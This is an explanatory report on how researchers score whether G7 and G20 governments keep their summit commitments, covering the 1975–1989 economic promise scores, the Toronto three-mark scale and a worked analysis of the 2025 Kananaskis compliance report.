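# Follow-through on G7 and G20 summit commitments

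## What G7 and G20 leaders promise and how the promises are judged

The Group of Seven (G7) and the Group of Twenty (G20) are informal groups of governments whose leaders meet about once a year and issue written promises on subjects ranging from inflation and foreign aid to border control and artificial intelligence. Neither group can force a member to keep its promises. Two economists scored how far governments had kept the economic promises of 1975–1989, and a research group at the University of Toronto has scored a selection of promises every year since 1996. These scores are the main evidence on how well governments keep their summit promises.

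### Two groups without a treaty

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part, so a G7 scoring table has eight columns. *France's action in the G7* (French Foreign Ministry, 2026) traces the group to the first oil crisis. Six countries met at Rambouillet, near Paris, in 1975, Canada joined in 1976 and the European Commission joined in 1977. Russia joined in 1998, making the group the G8, until the other members excluded it in 2014 over its invasion of Crimea. The presidency rotates, and the country that holds it hosts the summit, organises the ministers' meetings, provides the resources and decides which outsiders to invite. France hosted the 2026 summit at Evian, and the United States has the presidency in 2027.

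Finance ministers and central bankers founded the G20 in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and national leaders began meeting as the G20 during the global financial crisis of 2008. Its members are the seven G7 countries and twelve others: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. The European Union is also a member, and the African Union joined in 2023. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?* puts the members' combined share of world output at about 85 percent. Members decide by consensus. For most of the year before each summit, senior advisers called sherpas negotiate the text that the leaders will issue, while finance officials work on a parallel track. Like the G7, the G20 has no permanent staff, so the current host works with the previous and next hosts in a group called the troika.

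No treaty fixes who belongs to the G20, so a host can largely decide. The American government boycotted the Johannesburg summit of November 2025, and the other members issued their declaration anyway, according to Kirton (2025), the political scientist who directs the Toronto group. It is therefore unclear whether the Johannesburg promises bind Washington. The United States is the next host, and its invitation list for the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December 2026 leaves out South Africa and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026).

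A government that breaks a summit promise faces no court, fine or suspension. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that G20 agreements lack the force of international law, and delivery depends on the political will of each state. A leader who breaks a promise does risk losing credibility. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), the rulebook for the Toronto scores, argues that leaders would hardly put time and reputation into promises they did not intend to keep. This argument has some merit, but leaders also gain from the announcement itself and may have left office by the time anyone checks whether the promise was kept.

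### What the leaders put in writing

The document that leaders issue together at a summit is a communiqué, though it may be titled a declaration or statement. Some summits end with one long text. At Kananaskis, Canada, in 2025, the leaders could not agree on one, so they issued seven short statements and a chair's summary. The Global Summitry Project's *G7 Canada 2025, Kananaskis Summit* attributes the lack of agreement to divisions between the United States and the other members. The leaders at Evian also issued separate texts by subject, including critical minerals, drug trafficking, cancer and an Ebola outbreak, according to the French Foreign Ministry.

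Researchers break these texts into commitments. A commitment is a separate, measurable promise of future action that binds the members politically; praise, regret and general hopes do not count. The G7's 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, produced 469 commitments (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025, *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*). Kananaskis produced 148 (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*), and Evian produced 182 (Kirton, 2026, *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*). Kirton, Kulik and Warren (2025) put the long-run G7 average at 151 per summit, and their tally for Kananaskis works out at one commitment for every 41 words.

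*G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton 2026) lists 3,656 G20 commitments from the 19 summits held between 2008 and 2024. The number per summit ranges from 61 at Toronto in 2010 to 531 at Hamburg in 2017.

A count of this kind is a poor guide to how much the leaders took on, because it counts specific and general promises equally. At Apulia they promised to make about $50 billion in loans available to Ukraine by the end of the year, to be repaid from the income on frozen Russian assets. At Kananaskis they reiterated their "commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East."

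Nobody can check every commitment, so the Toronto group picks a small number of priority commitments after each summit and scores only those. It picked 20 of the 469 from Apulia and 20 of the 148 from Kananaskis. Every average in its reports covers only the selected commitments.

### Three separate questions about a promise

Saying that leaders kept a commitment can mean at least three things. At Kananaskis, the leaders said they were determined to strengthen border management and enforcement, and Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave all eight members the top mark for this commitment. The mark establishes only that the governments acted as promised.

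These governments did not necessarily act because of the promise. Migration was a heated subject in the domestic politics of several of the countries, and their governments would probably have tightened border enforcement without the summit. The Toronto scorers do not claim that the summit caused the action. Under the Global Governance Program's rules, a government that fulfils a commitment by chance can still count as having complied. One that ratified a treaty years before the leaders promised to ratify it also gets full marks, as long as it does not withdraw. The programme states explicitly that crediting the summit with the result requires process tracing, a step-by-step reconstruction of how a government came to its decision.

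The Ukraine loans look like better evidence of the summit's influence, because the scheme needed several governments to act together and they committed to it at Apulia. But the leaders may only have announced what their finance ministries had already worked out. A compliance score can't settle this, because it doesn't measure what the same governments would have done without the promise.

A third question is whether the action achieved its aim. Stricter border enforcement may not reduce smuggling, which also depends on wars, wages and the ingenuity of smugglers. The Global Governance Program treats impact as a later stage of analysis and suggests, as a first approximation, multiplying each member's compliance score by the size of its economy. Weighting members this way is reasonable, since a broken promise by the United States usually matters more than one by Argentina. But the result still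 measures only whether governments acted, so a large economy that fully carried out an ineffective policy would score near the top.

The programme accepts that a government may be wise to drop a commitment when world conditions have changed dramatically or when new knowledge points to a better solution.

### Who keeps score

Most compliance figures come from the G7 Research Group, which scholars and students at the University of Toronto founded in 1987, and from its sister group for the G20. Volunteers write the reports from public documents and press coverage, without direct funding, and the report on Kananaskis is 671 pages long. The group invites corrections and will revise a score if new material turns up. It has applied one scale to every member and a wide range of subjects for three decades, and no other scorekeeper has a comparable record. Its weakness is that volunteers, many of them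 students, must judge from outside whether a ministry has done enough.

International organisations monitor compliance when the leaders ask them to. At the 2009 London summit, the G20 asked the World Trade Organization to report publicly on whether members were refraining from new barriers to trade and investment. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and the United Nations trade and development body also monitor protectionist measures, and the International Monetary Fund reports on progress towards the G20's growth goals. These bodies have professional staff and access to official data, but G20 members control the governance or financing of most of them. This gives the organisations' officials a reason to describe a large member's failures gently.

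Governments also report on themselves. The G20's Development Working Group, a committee of officials, has published regular updates on development promises since 2013, and the G20's anti-corruption working group issues progress reports. Officials know better than any outsider what their own ministries have spent or changed, but they have little reason to report what the ministries left undone.

Campaign groups track the promises they care about. ONE, an anti-poverty organisation, spent years tracking the aid that the G8 had promised to Africa. Such a group can examine a single promise in more detail than a volunteer with 20 commitments to cover, and it will keep asking about the promise after the summit's host has turned to other matters. But these groups don't choose promises at random, and the Global Governance Program cautions that both civil-society groups and governments tend to favour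 commitments that reflect their own interests.

### From marks to percentages

The Toronto scale has three marks. A member gets +1 for keeping a commitment fully or nearly so, 0 for keeping it in part or having work in progress, and −1 for failing or acting against it. The average of the members' marks is the compliance score, which lies between −1 and +1. For the public the group often converts it:

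percentage score = (compliance score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

A score of −1 becomes 0%, a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of +1 becomes 100%. The result is an average score expressed as a percentage, though it is easy to mistake for the share of promises kept. Suppose eight members promise to double their spending on vaccines. If all eight get halfway there, each scores 0 and the percentage is 50%. The percentage is also 50% if four members double their spending, scoring +1 each, and the other four do nothing, scoring −1 each.

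Real reports contain similar pairs. The table compares the two imagined cases with three commitments scored by Rudolph and MacKellar and by van Nieuwstadt and Goheen. The last column shows the full-compliance rate, which is the share of marks that are +1.

| Commitment | +1 | 0 | −1 | Compliance score | Percentage score | Full-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined: all eight do half | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
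| Imagined: four do everything, four nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Apulia 2024: support and finance for climate adaptation | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 13% |
| Kananaskis 2025: help for countries facing debt problems | 2 | 5 | 1 | +0.13 | 56% | 25% |
| Kananaskis 2025: common understanding of repression across borders | 4 | 1 | 3 | +0.13 | 56% | 50% |

The last two rows both score 56%, but for different reasons. On debt, most members took some action but few did everything they had promised. On repression by foreign governments, half the members did what they had promised and three failed outright. Someone relying on one particular government would want to know which pattern produced the score.

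### Base rates and reference classes

Past scores are also tempting to use for prediction. Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in past cases. Suppose a builder says a new kitchen will take six weeks. If 8 of the builder's last 20 kitchens were ready on time, the base rate is 40%. That is a sensible starting point before considering anything special about this kitchen, such as an awkward wall or an unusually well-organised client.

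Those 20 kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the base rate is calculated. Someone has to choose that set. Including all the builder's jobs, even bathrooms and roofs, would give more cases but less similar ones. Kitchens of the same size in houses of the same age would be closer to this job, but there might be only two of them. If the builder supplied the list of past jobs, one would also want to know how the builder picked them.

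The percentage score averages marks for full, partial and failed compliance, so it can't be read as the share of promises that members keep. Kirton gives an average of 71% for the G20, from 447 assessments of commitments made since 2008. That is equivalent to a compliance score of +0.42, which many mixtures of marks could produce. If no member ever failed outright, 42% of the marks would be +1 and 58% would be 0. If no member ever partly kept a promise, 71% would be +1 and 29% would be −1. The full-compliance rate could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 71%, and only the individual marks can narrow the range.

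A forecaster judging whether leaders will keep a promise can choose among several reference classes, or sets of similar past promises. Promises on financial regulation may be a poor guide to promises on corruption, and the G7's record may be a poor guide to the G20's, because the G20 includes countries such as China and Saudi Arabia. If leaders have only recently taken up a subject, there may be no close reference class, and the forecaster has to decide which older promises are similar enough to count.

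## Economic promises of 1975–1989: the first scores

Two economists, George von Furstenberg of Indiana University and Joseph Daniels of Marquette University, compiled the oldest reference class of summit promises. Their *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?* (1992) set out to replace conflicting impressions that were not based on a count. A German newspaper had written in 1988 that governments mostly ignored what they agreed at summits, or else followed it to disastrous effect. A year later Peter Hajnal, who edited a collection of the summit documents, concluded that the leaders generally "make decisions that stick."

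### From communiqué to number

The two economists went through the economic communiqués of the first fifteen summits, from 1975 to 1989, and kept the 209 undertakings on the economy, trade and energy that were specific enough to score. At Bonn in 1978, for example, Italy promised to raise its 1979 growth rate 1.5 percentage points above the 1978 rate. The G7 Research Group's *List of Individual Commitments* includes that promise along with many that no formula could score, such as the 1976 goal of "an equitable and productive relationship among all peoples." Bonn had 26 scorable undertakings, the most of any summit, while Tokyo in 1986 had only 4.

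Each one received a score from a simple ratio:

score = change achieved ÷ change promised, limited to the range from −1 to +1

Suppose a country growing at 3% promises 5% for next year. If growth reaches 4%, the score is (4 − 3) ÷ (5 − 3) = 0.5. If growth drops to 2%, the score is −0.5. If growth reaches 6%, the result is 1.5, but the formula caps the score at 1 because more change than promised is not necessarily better. By the same arithmetic, if Italian growth had risen by 0.6 of a point after Bonn, the Italian promise would have scored 0.4.

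Unlike the three-mark Toronto scale, this one is continuous, and nobody has to judge whether a ministry has done enough. The score is not adjusted for events such as an oil shock or a lost election, on the argument that leaders know the risks when they make an unqualified promise. The drawback is that the score depends heavily on the size of the promise. A government that promises to cut inflation from 5% to 4.8% and sees it rise to 5.2% gets −1, the worst possible score, for missing its target by 0.4 percentage points. One that promises to cut it from 12% to 6% and reaches 9% gets 0.5, though it missed by three points.

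Most of the promises concerned outcomes, which governments influence but don't control. Over 40% were promises to reduce inflation in the coming year. Growth targets were also common. According to a State Department record of the 1977 London summit, Germany pledged growth of 4.5–5%, Japan 6.7% and the United States 5.8%. Only ten of the 209 scores concerned direct policy measures, such as a particular budget change.

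### The results

The 209 scores average 0.317. *G8 Summits and Compliance* (Kokotsis and Daniels, 1999) gives a slightly different version of the table, with 203 scores and an average of 0.307. The figures below come from that version and leave out two small categories. The fourth column gives the standard error, which is roughly how far from zero chance alone could easily move the average if the promises had no effect. The last column is the average divided by this error.

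| Subject | Scores | Average | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 203 | 0.307 | 0.070 | 4.39 |
| International trade | 7 | 0.734 | 0.408 | 1.80 |
| Energy | 25 | 0.660 | 0.204 | 3.24 |
| Economic growth | 17 | 0.397 | 0.250 | 1.59 |
| Government budgets | 40 | 0.259 | 0.160 | 1.62 |
| Inflation | 80 | 0.221 | 0.113 | 1.96 |
| Interest rates | 20 | 0.221 | 0.229 | 0.97 |
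| Exchange rates | 2 | −0.700 | 1.000 | −0.70 |

As a rule of thumb, a ratio above 2 means that chance is an unlikely explanation, and for a group as small as seven scores the ratio should exceed 2.5. Energy is the only subject in the table that meets this standard. Trade has the highest average, but seven scores are too few to support a conclusion, and most of them concern Japanese trade restraint. The exchange-rate figure is very poor, but it is based on only two promises. Inflation falls just below the threshold here and just above it in the version with 209 scores, so neither result is strong evidence.

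Britain (0.413) and Canada (0.409) have the highest scores among the countries, and France (0.240) and the United States (0.246) the lowest. The standard error for each country is about 0.2, which is larger than the gap between Britain and France, and in the 209-score version Japan replaces the United States as second from last. Kirton (2006), in *Explaining Compliance with G8 Financial and Development Commitments*, points out that the two lowest countries have presidents and the two highest have classic parliamentary systems, but seven countries with overlapping scores are not enough to establish this pattern.

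Averages for single summits vary much more widely, from 0.86 for Venice in 1987 to −0.45 for Toronto in 1988. A forecast for Toronto based on the previous year's summit would have been badly wrong.

### Could the promises have meant nothing?

Von Furstenberg and Daniels tested their average score against the hypothesis that the leaders promised almost no change and the summits had no influence on what followed. In that case, ordinary economic swings would be much larger than the promised changes, and the ratio would be +1 or −1 about equally often. Such scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average of N such scores is 1 ÷ √(N − 1), which is 0.070 for 203 scores.

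The actual average of 0.307 is more than four times as large, so the hypothesis fails. The test is also fairly strict because it uses a standard deviation of 1, the largest possible for scores between −1 and +1 that average zero. The actual scores had a standard deviation of 0.684.

However, the formula treats the 203 scores as independent, while inflation in the seven countries tends to rise and fall together, often because of shared causes such as oil prices. The 80 national inflation scores therefore contain much less information than 80 unrelated scores would. To correct for this, the table that Kokotsis and Daniels printed also gives a result with 12 group-wide inflation scores in place of the 80 national ones. The average rises to 0.355 on 135 scores, with a standard error of 0.086. The average is still about four times its standard error, so the overall result holds.

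Leaders who promised lower inflation whenever it was about to fall anyway would also have passed this test. Von Furstenberg and Daniels wrote that they "dare not say" whether the positive average reflected good forecasting or real policy effort.

### Forecasts as a baseline

Measuring a summit's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. In work published in 1993, which Kokotsis and Daniels summarise, the two economists used the OECD's regular forecasts for the main economies. Suppose inflation is 8%, the OECD forecasts 7% and the leaders promise 6%. The promise's ambition is the one point by which it goes beyond the forecast. If inflation then falls to 7%, the promise scores 0.5, although forecasters already expected that fall. If inflation falls to 6.5%, the extra half-point fall could be due to the summit or to luck.

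Kokotsis and Daniels conclude from this evidence that the promises were ambitious and that compliance was low but positive. They contrast this finding with a remark by a sherpa at the 1997 Denver summit that summits tend to "under-promise and over-deliver."

The method assumes that the forecasts are independent of the promises. Kokotsis and Daniels consider this reasonable because the OECD produced its forecasts so close to the time of the summits. But forecasts made that close to a summit may already reflect its promises, because forecasters follow what finance ministries are preparing. If the OECD had already counted on a spending package that Germany then announced at the summit, the forecast would include part of the effect it was supposed to exclude. Forecasts are also often wrong, and if the OECD expected too much inflation in a given year, an ordinary fall would look like governments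 keeping their word.

Forecasts are still a better baseline than none, and later scoring exercises mostly use none. Kirton and colleagues write that the early studies found members complying "to a greater degree than they otherwise would," but von Furstenberg and Daniels had left that question open in 1992.

### One third or two thirds?

Kokotsis and Daniels read the average of 0.317 as meaning that governments delivered roughly one third of what they had promised. The Toronto group converts the same average to a percentage with the formula (0.317 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100, which gives 66%. A reader who sees "32 percent" in one article and "66 percent" in another could easily conclude that governments had become twice as reliable, but both figures describe the same scores from fifteen summits.

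A Toronto scorer would not necessarily have found 66% either. If a government promises to cut inflation and inflation doesn't change, the ratio is 0, but a government that does nothing gets −1 on the Toronto scale. The midpoint means no change on the ratio scale and partial success on the Toronto scale, so arithmetic alone can't convert one score into the other. An average of 0.33 also doesn't mean that one third of each promise was delivered, since two promises kept in full and one completely reversed would give the same average.

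Kirton lists average compliance scores of 31% for 1975–1989, 39.3% for 1988–1995 and 46.3% for 1996–2005, and describes a rising record, but concedes that direct comparison is difficult. That difficulty matters more than the trend, because the three figures cover different subjects and the middle one covers only two countries. Kokotsis and Daniels, who between them had worked on the first two sets of scores, wrote that no definitive conclusion about rising or falling compliance was possible.

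### Conjectures that the scores did not support

Economists had several plausible ideas about which promises governments would keep, and Kokotsis and Daniels tested three of them against the scores. One was that governments would keep joint promises less well than national ones, because each could leave the effort to the others. The 25 scores for groups of countries average 0.314, almost the same as the 0.306 average of the 178 scores for single countries. The comparison is imperfect, though, because 80 national inflation scores could be replaced with 12 group-wide ones, which suggests that many "single-country" scores came from promises the leaders had made together.

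Another idea was that governments would keep promises about instruments better than promises about outcomes, since a cabinet can propose a tax cut but can't order prices to stop rising. The ten direct policy measures average 0.279, against 0.309 for everything else. Kokotsis and Daniels say that the scores "reveal the opposite" of the conjecture and infer that leaders have as much trouble adopting measures as predicting their effects. That inference is too strong for ten cases with a standard error of 0.333. The scores don't support the idea that instruments are safer promises, but only a very large advantage would have been detectable.

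Kokotsis and Daniels found no significant correlation between a country's score and the size of its economy, although Canada's high score and America's low one fit the last conjecture. The conjecture was that small countries might keep their word scrupulously to gain leverage over large ones, and that large countries might feel free to ignore their partners.

The political scientist Quan Li returned to the inflation promises in 2001 with a statistical model, which Kirton summarises. Governments complied more when the other governments did too. They complied less under coalitions or divided government, where one party does not control every branch, and in times of uncertainty. The domestic finding is plausible, since a divided government has trouble agreeing on the unpopular measures that bring inflation down. The evidence of reciprocity is harder to interpret, because a fall in oil prices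 lowers inflation in several countries at once, which could look as though governments were rewarding each other's compliance.

### The United States and Canada, 1988–1995

Ella Kokotsis, a researcher at the University of Toronto, produced the next scores, which covered the environment and development instead of economic targets. She scored how far the United States and Canada, the most and least powerful members, had kept 83 commitments from the summits of 1988 to 1995, using the three-mark scale that the Toronto group later adopted. A commitment could also score zero if something outside the executive branch had blocked it, so a president whose bill failed in Congress could receive a zero instead of a −1. Von Furstenberg and Daniels would not have made this allowance.

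| Subject | Commitments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance to Russia | 21 | 0.81 |
| Debt of developing countries | 13 | 0.73 |
| Climate change | 34 | 0.34 |
| Biodiversity | 15 | −0.13 |
| All four | 83 | 0.43 |

Canada averaged 0.53 and the United States 0.34. (Kirton gives the overall score as 39.3%, but 0.43 agrees with both the subject averages and the country averages.) On climate, the two countries were each marked on 34 commitments, making 68 marks. *Explaining Compliance with G7/8 Sustainable Development Commitments, 1975-2005* (Kokotsis 2006) reports that these marks added up to +23, which gives a climate average of 23/68, or 0.34. Canada scored 0.50 on climate and the United States 0.18.

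Kokotsis attributed the gap in follow-through between financial and environmental commitments mainly to the institutions responsible for follow-up. Finance ministries and treasuries, which were old and powerful, handled debt and aid to Russia. Their ministers met about four times a year on G7 business, while foreign ministers met once. The G7 countries were also the main shareholders of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which carried out much of the work. Environment departments were younger and poorer, and abroad they had to rely on scattered United Nations agencies in which every country has one vote.

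Interviews supported this account. One American official said that finance ministries had the best-developed systems for coordinating follow-through. Another said that Canada's foreign ministry kept a permanent summit office, while the United States had none and "the energy falls off dramatically post-summit."

The timing of the environmental scores also fits. Compliance on climate and biodiversity was no better than zero on balance from 1989 to 1991, then improved sharply in 1992. That year, governments opened the climate and biodiversity treaties for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and G7 environment ministers began to meet regularly. Kokotsis thinks both helped, but because they happened in the same year, it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each contributed.

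The finance-ministry explanation does not fit the results for 1975–1989 well. Subjects that finance ministries dominated, such as budgets and interest rates, had some of the lowest scores, while energy did well. Perhaps the difference lies in what the leaders promised. A treasury can forgive a debt or approve a loan, but it can only influence interest rates or growth. If so, Kokotsis's results fit the idea that promises within a government's control are easier to keep, which the ten policy measures had not supported. The G7 governments also badly wanted to assist Russia after the Soviet collapse. Kokotsis's results cover only two countries and four subjects, too few to rule out any of these explanations.

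Kirton later tested part of the argument on 42 finance-related commitments from 1996 onwards, recording whether finance ministers had repeated each one in their own statements. Repetition made no significant difference to the ordinary compliance scores. When he measured each score against the average for its summit, commitments that ministers had repeated in the year before or after the summit did better, and those they repeated in the summit year did worse. This is weak evidence that ministerial follow-up helps governments keep their promises, because the effect appears only after the adjustment and its direction depends on the year of repetition.

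### Why leaders might promise too much

To explain why leaders kept making promises they would only partly keep, von Furstenberg and Daniels suggested in 1992 that leaders weigh the appeal of a bold promise against the embarrassment of falling short. In a recession it may be safer to announce an ambitious target and miss it than to admit that little can be done. Voters learn to discount such announcements, but a leader who stopped exaggerating would not necessarily gain, because the audience that matters is at home and wants to see some effort.

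The scoring formula accounts for part of the shortfall. Scores are capped at +1, so a country gains nothing for beating its target but loses marks for missing it. Leaders who made honest forecasts, too high in some years and too low in others, would therefore still average less than 1. They would be unlikely to average as little as 0.31, though, unless their forecasts were very poor.

Von Furstenberg extended the argument in *Performance Measurement under Rational International Overpromising Regimes* (2008). He holds that promising somewhat more than anyone expects is a sustainable way to win elections and is, up to a point, productive. The exaggeration is also predictable, because its size varies with a country's social and economic circumstances. An observer can therefore estimate the usual exaggeration by regression, a statistical method for predicting one quantity from others, and subtract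 it from the official target to get the outcome a well-informed person would expect. Von Furstenberg applied the method to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, and argued that each country should be judged against its adjusted target.

Suppose two countries each pledge to cut emissions by 10%. Past patterns suggest that the first will deliver 60% of its pledge and the second 90%, so their adjusted targets are 6% and 9%. If the first then cuts emissions by 7% and the second by 8%, the first has exceeded its adjusted target and the second has missed its own, even though the second cut more. Adjusting targets this way is sensible for prediction but harder to defend as a way of holding governments to account, because it sets the easiest targets for the countries whose promises deserve the least trust.

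Battaglini and Harstad (2016) reached a related conclusion in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, using a formal model of environmental agreements. They argue that politicians who face re-election tend to negotiate treaties that are larger than they would otherwise choose and too weak to guarantee full implementation. If they are right, ambition and poor follow-through have a common cause, and a more ambitious text is not by itself a reason to expect more action.

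## The 2025 Kananaskis summit: how a scoring report is made

Von Furstenberg and Daniels could calculate a score from two numbers, the change promised and the change achieved. Most summit promises contain no numbers, so the Toronto scores depend on decisions about what counts as a promise, which promises to check, what keeping them would require and whether a government has done enough. In the final report on Kananaskis, which covers 18 June 2025 to 1 June 2026, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen give the G7 an average of +0.61, or 80%.

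### Which sentences count

The Global Governance Program's manual, in its version of May 2026, sets five tests for a commitment:

- It must be discrete, meaning that it names a separate action or goal.
- It must be precise enough to measure. "Growth" passes because it has a standard measure, while "prosperity" on its own usually fails.
- It must bind the members politically. "We will" and "we pledge" pass, but "we welcome" and "we look forward to" fail.
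- It must concern future action. A pledge to continue an existing policy passes, on the theory that the policy might otherwise lapse.
- It must bind the members themselves or a body they largely control. "NATO should" can therefore be a G7 promise, but "all states should" can't.

The tests leave plenty of room for judgement. "Peace" on its own is usually too vague to qualify, but the leaders' "commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East" became one of the 20 priority commitments.

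The count also depends on wording. Under the manual, a pledge to reduce dependence on imported energy through conservation and alternative sources counts as two commitments, because analysts can measure the two methods separately. A list that follows the word "including" normally counts as one. The way officials drafted the sentences could therefore explain part of the difference between the 469 commitments at Apulia and the 148 at Kananaskis.

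### From 148 commitments to 20

The number of commitments the group can score depends largely on how many volunteers it has. Twenty commitments were 14% of the Kananaskis total and 4% of the Apulia total.

The selectors look first for importance and breadth. Under the Global Governance Program's criteria, they should choose at least two commitments from each of the summit's main themes and at least one from each document, roughly in proportion to each document's share of all the summit's commitments. They may then favour commitments that governments can fulfil within a year, that have reliable public evidence or that suit an existing scoring guideline.

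According to *G7 France*, published before the Evian summit, the Kananaskis selection had six commitments on the digital economy and four on the environment. It had two each on regional security, development, migration and transnational repression (governments' harassment of critics living abroad), and one each on trade in critical minerals and on infrastructure.

The digital economy made up 47% of all the Kananaskis commitments, as *G7 France* also reports, but only 30% of the selection, which lowered the average slightly. The six selected digital commitments scored 91% and the other fourteen 76%. If the unselected commitments resembled the selected ones, a selection that was 47% digital would have scored about 83%.

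### Turning a sentence into a test

For each selected commitment, one person writes a guideline and others review it. The guideline quotes the commitment, separates its goal from the means of reaching it, gives the background and describes what would earn each of the three marks. The Global Governance Program wants a single author for all the guidelines so that they are consistent.

Under the general scoring rules, parts of a promise joined by "and" normally carry equal weight. Items named after "including" usually count for more than unnamed ones, and a specific part of a promise counts for more than a vague part. The rules also include formulas for money promised over several years.

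The boundary between partial and full compliance is harder to define. One of the manual's sample guidelines concerns a 2010 G20 promise to improve oversight of hedge funds, credit-rating agencies and derivatives. A country that introduces no new measures gets −1. One that introduces new policies consistently with other countries and without discrimination gets +1. One that introduces "few new policies" and neglects that consistency gets 0. Careful analysts could easily disagree about whether three new policies count as "few".

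Analysts then spend two to five months collecting evidence on each member from public sources. They give priority to government press releases, followed by international organisations and established news outlets. An official's public mention of the promise is the weakest kind of action. New money, staff and programmes count for more, and new laws and enforcement rank higher still. Analysts judge the actions together, since "individual actions rarely warrant a score on their own." If a government has taken dozens of relevant actions, about eight good examples are enough for full marks, with a footnote mentioning the rest.

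Relying on press releases probably raises the scores, because ministries announce new programmes more readily than delays and cancellations. Analysts are also supposed to look for actions that contradict the promise, but those are harder to find in a ministry's own publications.

### A vague promise that scored 100%

At Kananaskis the leaders said they would continue to work with emerging and developing countries on "quality infrastructure, such as economic corridors." An economic corridor is a network of transport, energy or other infrastructure that links important regions. The pledge passes the five tests, but it includes no sum, deadline or number of projects, and it commits governments only to continuing something they were already doing.

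Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave all eight members +1. Action on the subject was easy to find. A month before the scoring period ended, the G7 (2026) published its *New G7 Approach to Economic Corridors*, in which the members supported a joint strategy for such projects.

A year earlier, Rudolph and MacKellar had scored a more demanding promise on the same subject, to mobilise up to $600 billion for infrastructure in partner countries by 2027. Seven members received +1 and the United States 0, for a score of 94%, which was lower than the score for the Kananaskis promise.

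### A delivered roadmap that scored 31%

The lowest score at Kananaskis was for a promise with a much more definite product. The leaders promised a roadmap towards markets in which critical minerals meet standards for responsible production. Manufacturers need these minerals, which include lithium and rare earths, for batteries and electronics. Under the G7's action plan, ministers were to produce the roadmap before the end of 2025. The G7's *Roadmap to Promote Standards-based Markets for Critical Minerals* (2025) came out on 31 October, two months early.

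Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave France, Germany and Japan −1 and the other five members 0, so the average was −3 ÷ 8 = −0.38, or 31%.

The leaders had also promised to develop the roadmap with industry, resource-producing countries, Indigenous peoples, unions and others. It was supposed to set minimum criteria for these markets and improve the tracing of minerals to their source, and the governments were going to evaluate the effects on markets. A member could fall short on these points even though the roadmap existed. But the manual reserves −1 for complete or nearly complete failure, which seems harsh for governments whose group had published the promised roadmap on time. After the scoring period ended, the G7 (2026) reaffirmed the roadmap at Evian in a declaration that also discussed price floors and joint purchasing.

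The G7 published the roadmap by the end of 2025, but someone who had forecast in June that the roadmap promise would get a high compliance score would have been badly wrong.

### Inside the 80%

Scoring eight members on 20 commitments gives 160 marks. In van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's table, 106 of these are +1, 45 are 0 and 9 are −1. The compliance score is (106 − 9) ÷ 160 = 0.61, which converts to 80%. The full-compliance rate is lower, at 106 ÷ 160, or 66%, because it leaves out the partial marks, which the compliance score counts as half. Members took at least partial action in 151 of the 160 cases, or 94%.

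Only four of the 20 commitments were fully kept by all eight members. They concerned biodiversity, investment in quantum technology, border management and infrastructure. (The report's summary gives border management 94%, but the table shows eight marks of +1.) Twelve commitments were fully kept by at least six members, and 16 by at least four. No commitment had more than three failures.

For a forecaster, the natural starting point for whether one government will fully keep one promise is 66%, rather than the 80% figure. For whether every member will do so, it is 4 in 20, or 20%.

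The same marks, sorted by member, show how much the percentage score can hide:

| Member | +1 | 0 | −1 | Percentage score | Full-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18 | 2 | 0 | 95% | 90% |
| Canada | 17 | 3 | 0 | 93% | 85% |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 4 | 0 | 90% | 80% |
| Germany | 13 | 5 | 2 | 78% | 65% |
| Italy | 12 | 7 | 1 | 78% | 60% |
| France | 11 | 7 | 2 | 73% | 55% |
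| United States | 12 | 5 | 3 | 73% | 60% |
| Japan | 7 | 12 | 1 | 65% | 35% |

Japan failed outright on only one commitment, but it fully kept just seven, about a third of them. France and the United States have the same score, though the United States fully kept more commitments and also failed on more. Its three failures were on peace in the Middle East, pressure on Russia and help for countries with debt problems.

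Japan's result may partly reflect the evidence available to volunteers. The Global Governance Program acknowledges that information about some members is incomplete and that gaps tend to lower their scores. A group based at an English-speaking university could well miss Japanese documents. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Japan scored 90% for the Apulia summit under the same system.

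The European Union benefits from having its own scoring rule. If most of its G7 member states have not put an EU directive into national law, the Union gets a partial mark, but it gets a full mark if it takes legal action against most of them. This is a reasonable test of what the EU's institutions did, but the Union may get a full mark without the promised result. It has had the highest or joint-highest score for each of the last six summits.

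Summit hosts do not reliably score high. Canada came second after hosting Kananaskis, but Italy came fifth after hosting Apulia, and Japan tied for last after hosting Hiroshima in 2023.

### Why the score fell

The group publishes an interim report about halfway between summits and a final report just before the next summit. The table combines figures from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen with those from Rudolph and MacKellar. The last column shows the difference between the highest and lowest members' scores on the −1 to +1 scale.

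| Summit | Interim score | Final score | Gap between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, virtual | 93% | 96% | 0.15 |
| 2021, Cornwall | 85% | 90% | 0.36 |
| 2022, Elmau | 85% | 90% | 0.43 |
| 2023, Hiroshima | 91% | 96% | 0.10 |
| 2024, Apulia | 88% | 92% | 0.45 |
| 2025, Kananaskis | 75% | 80% | 0.60 |

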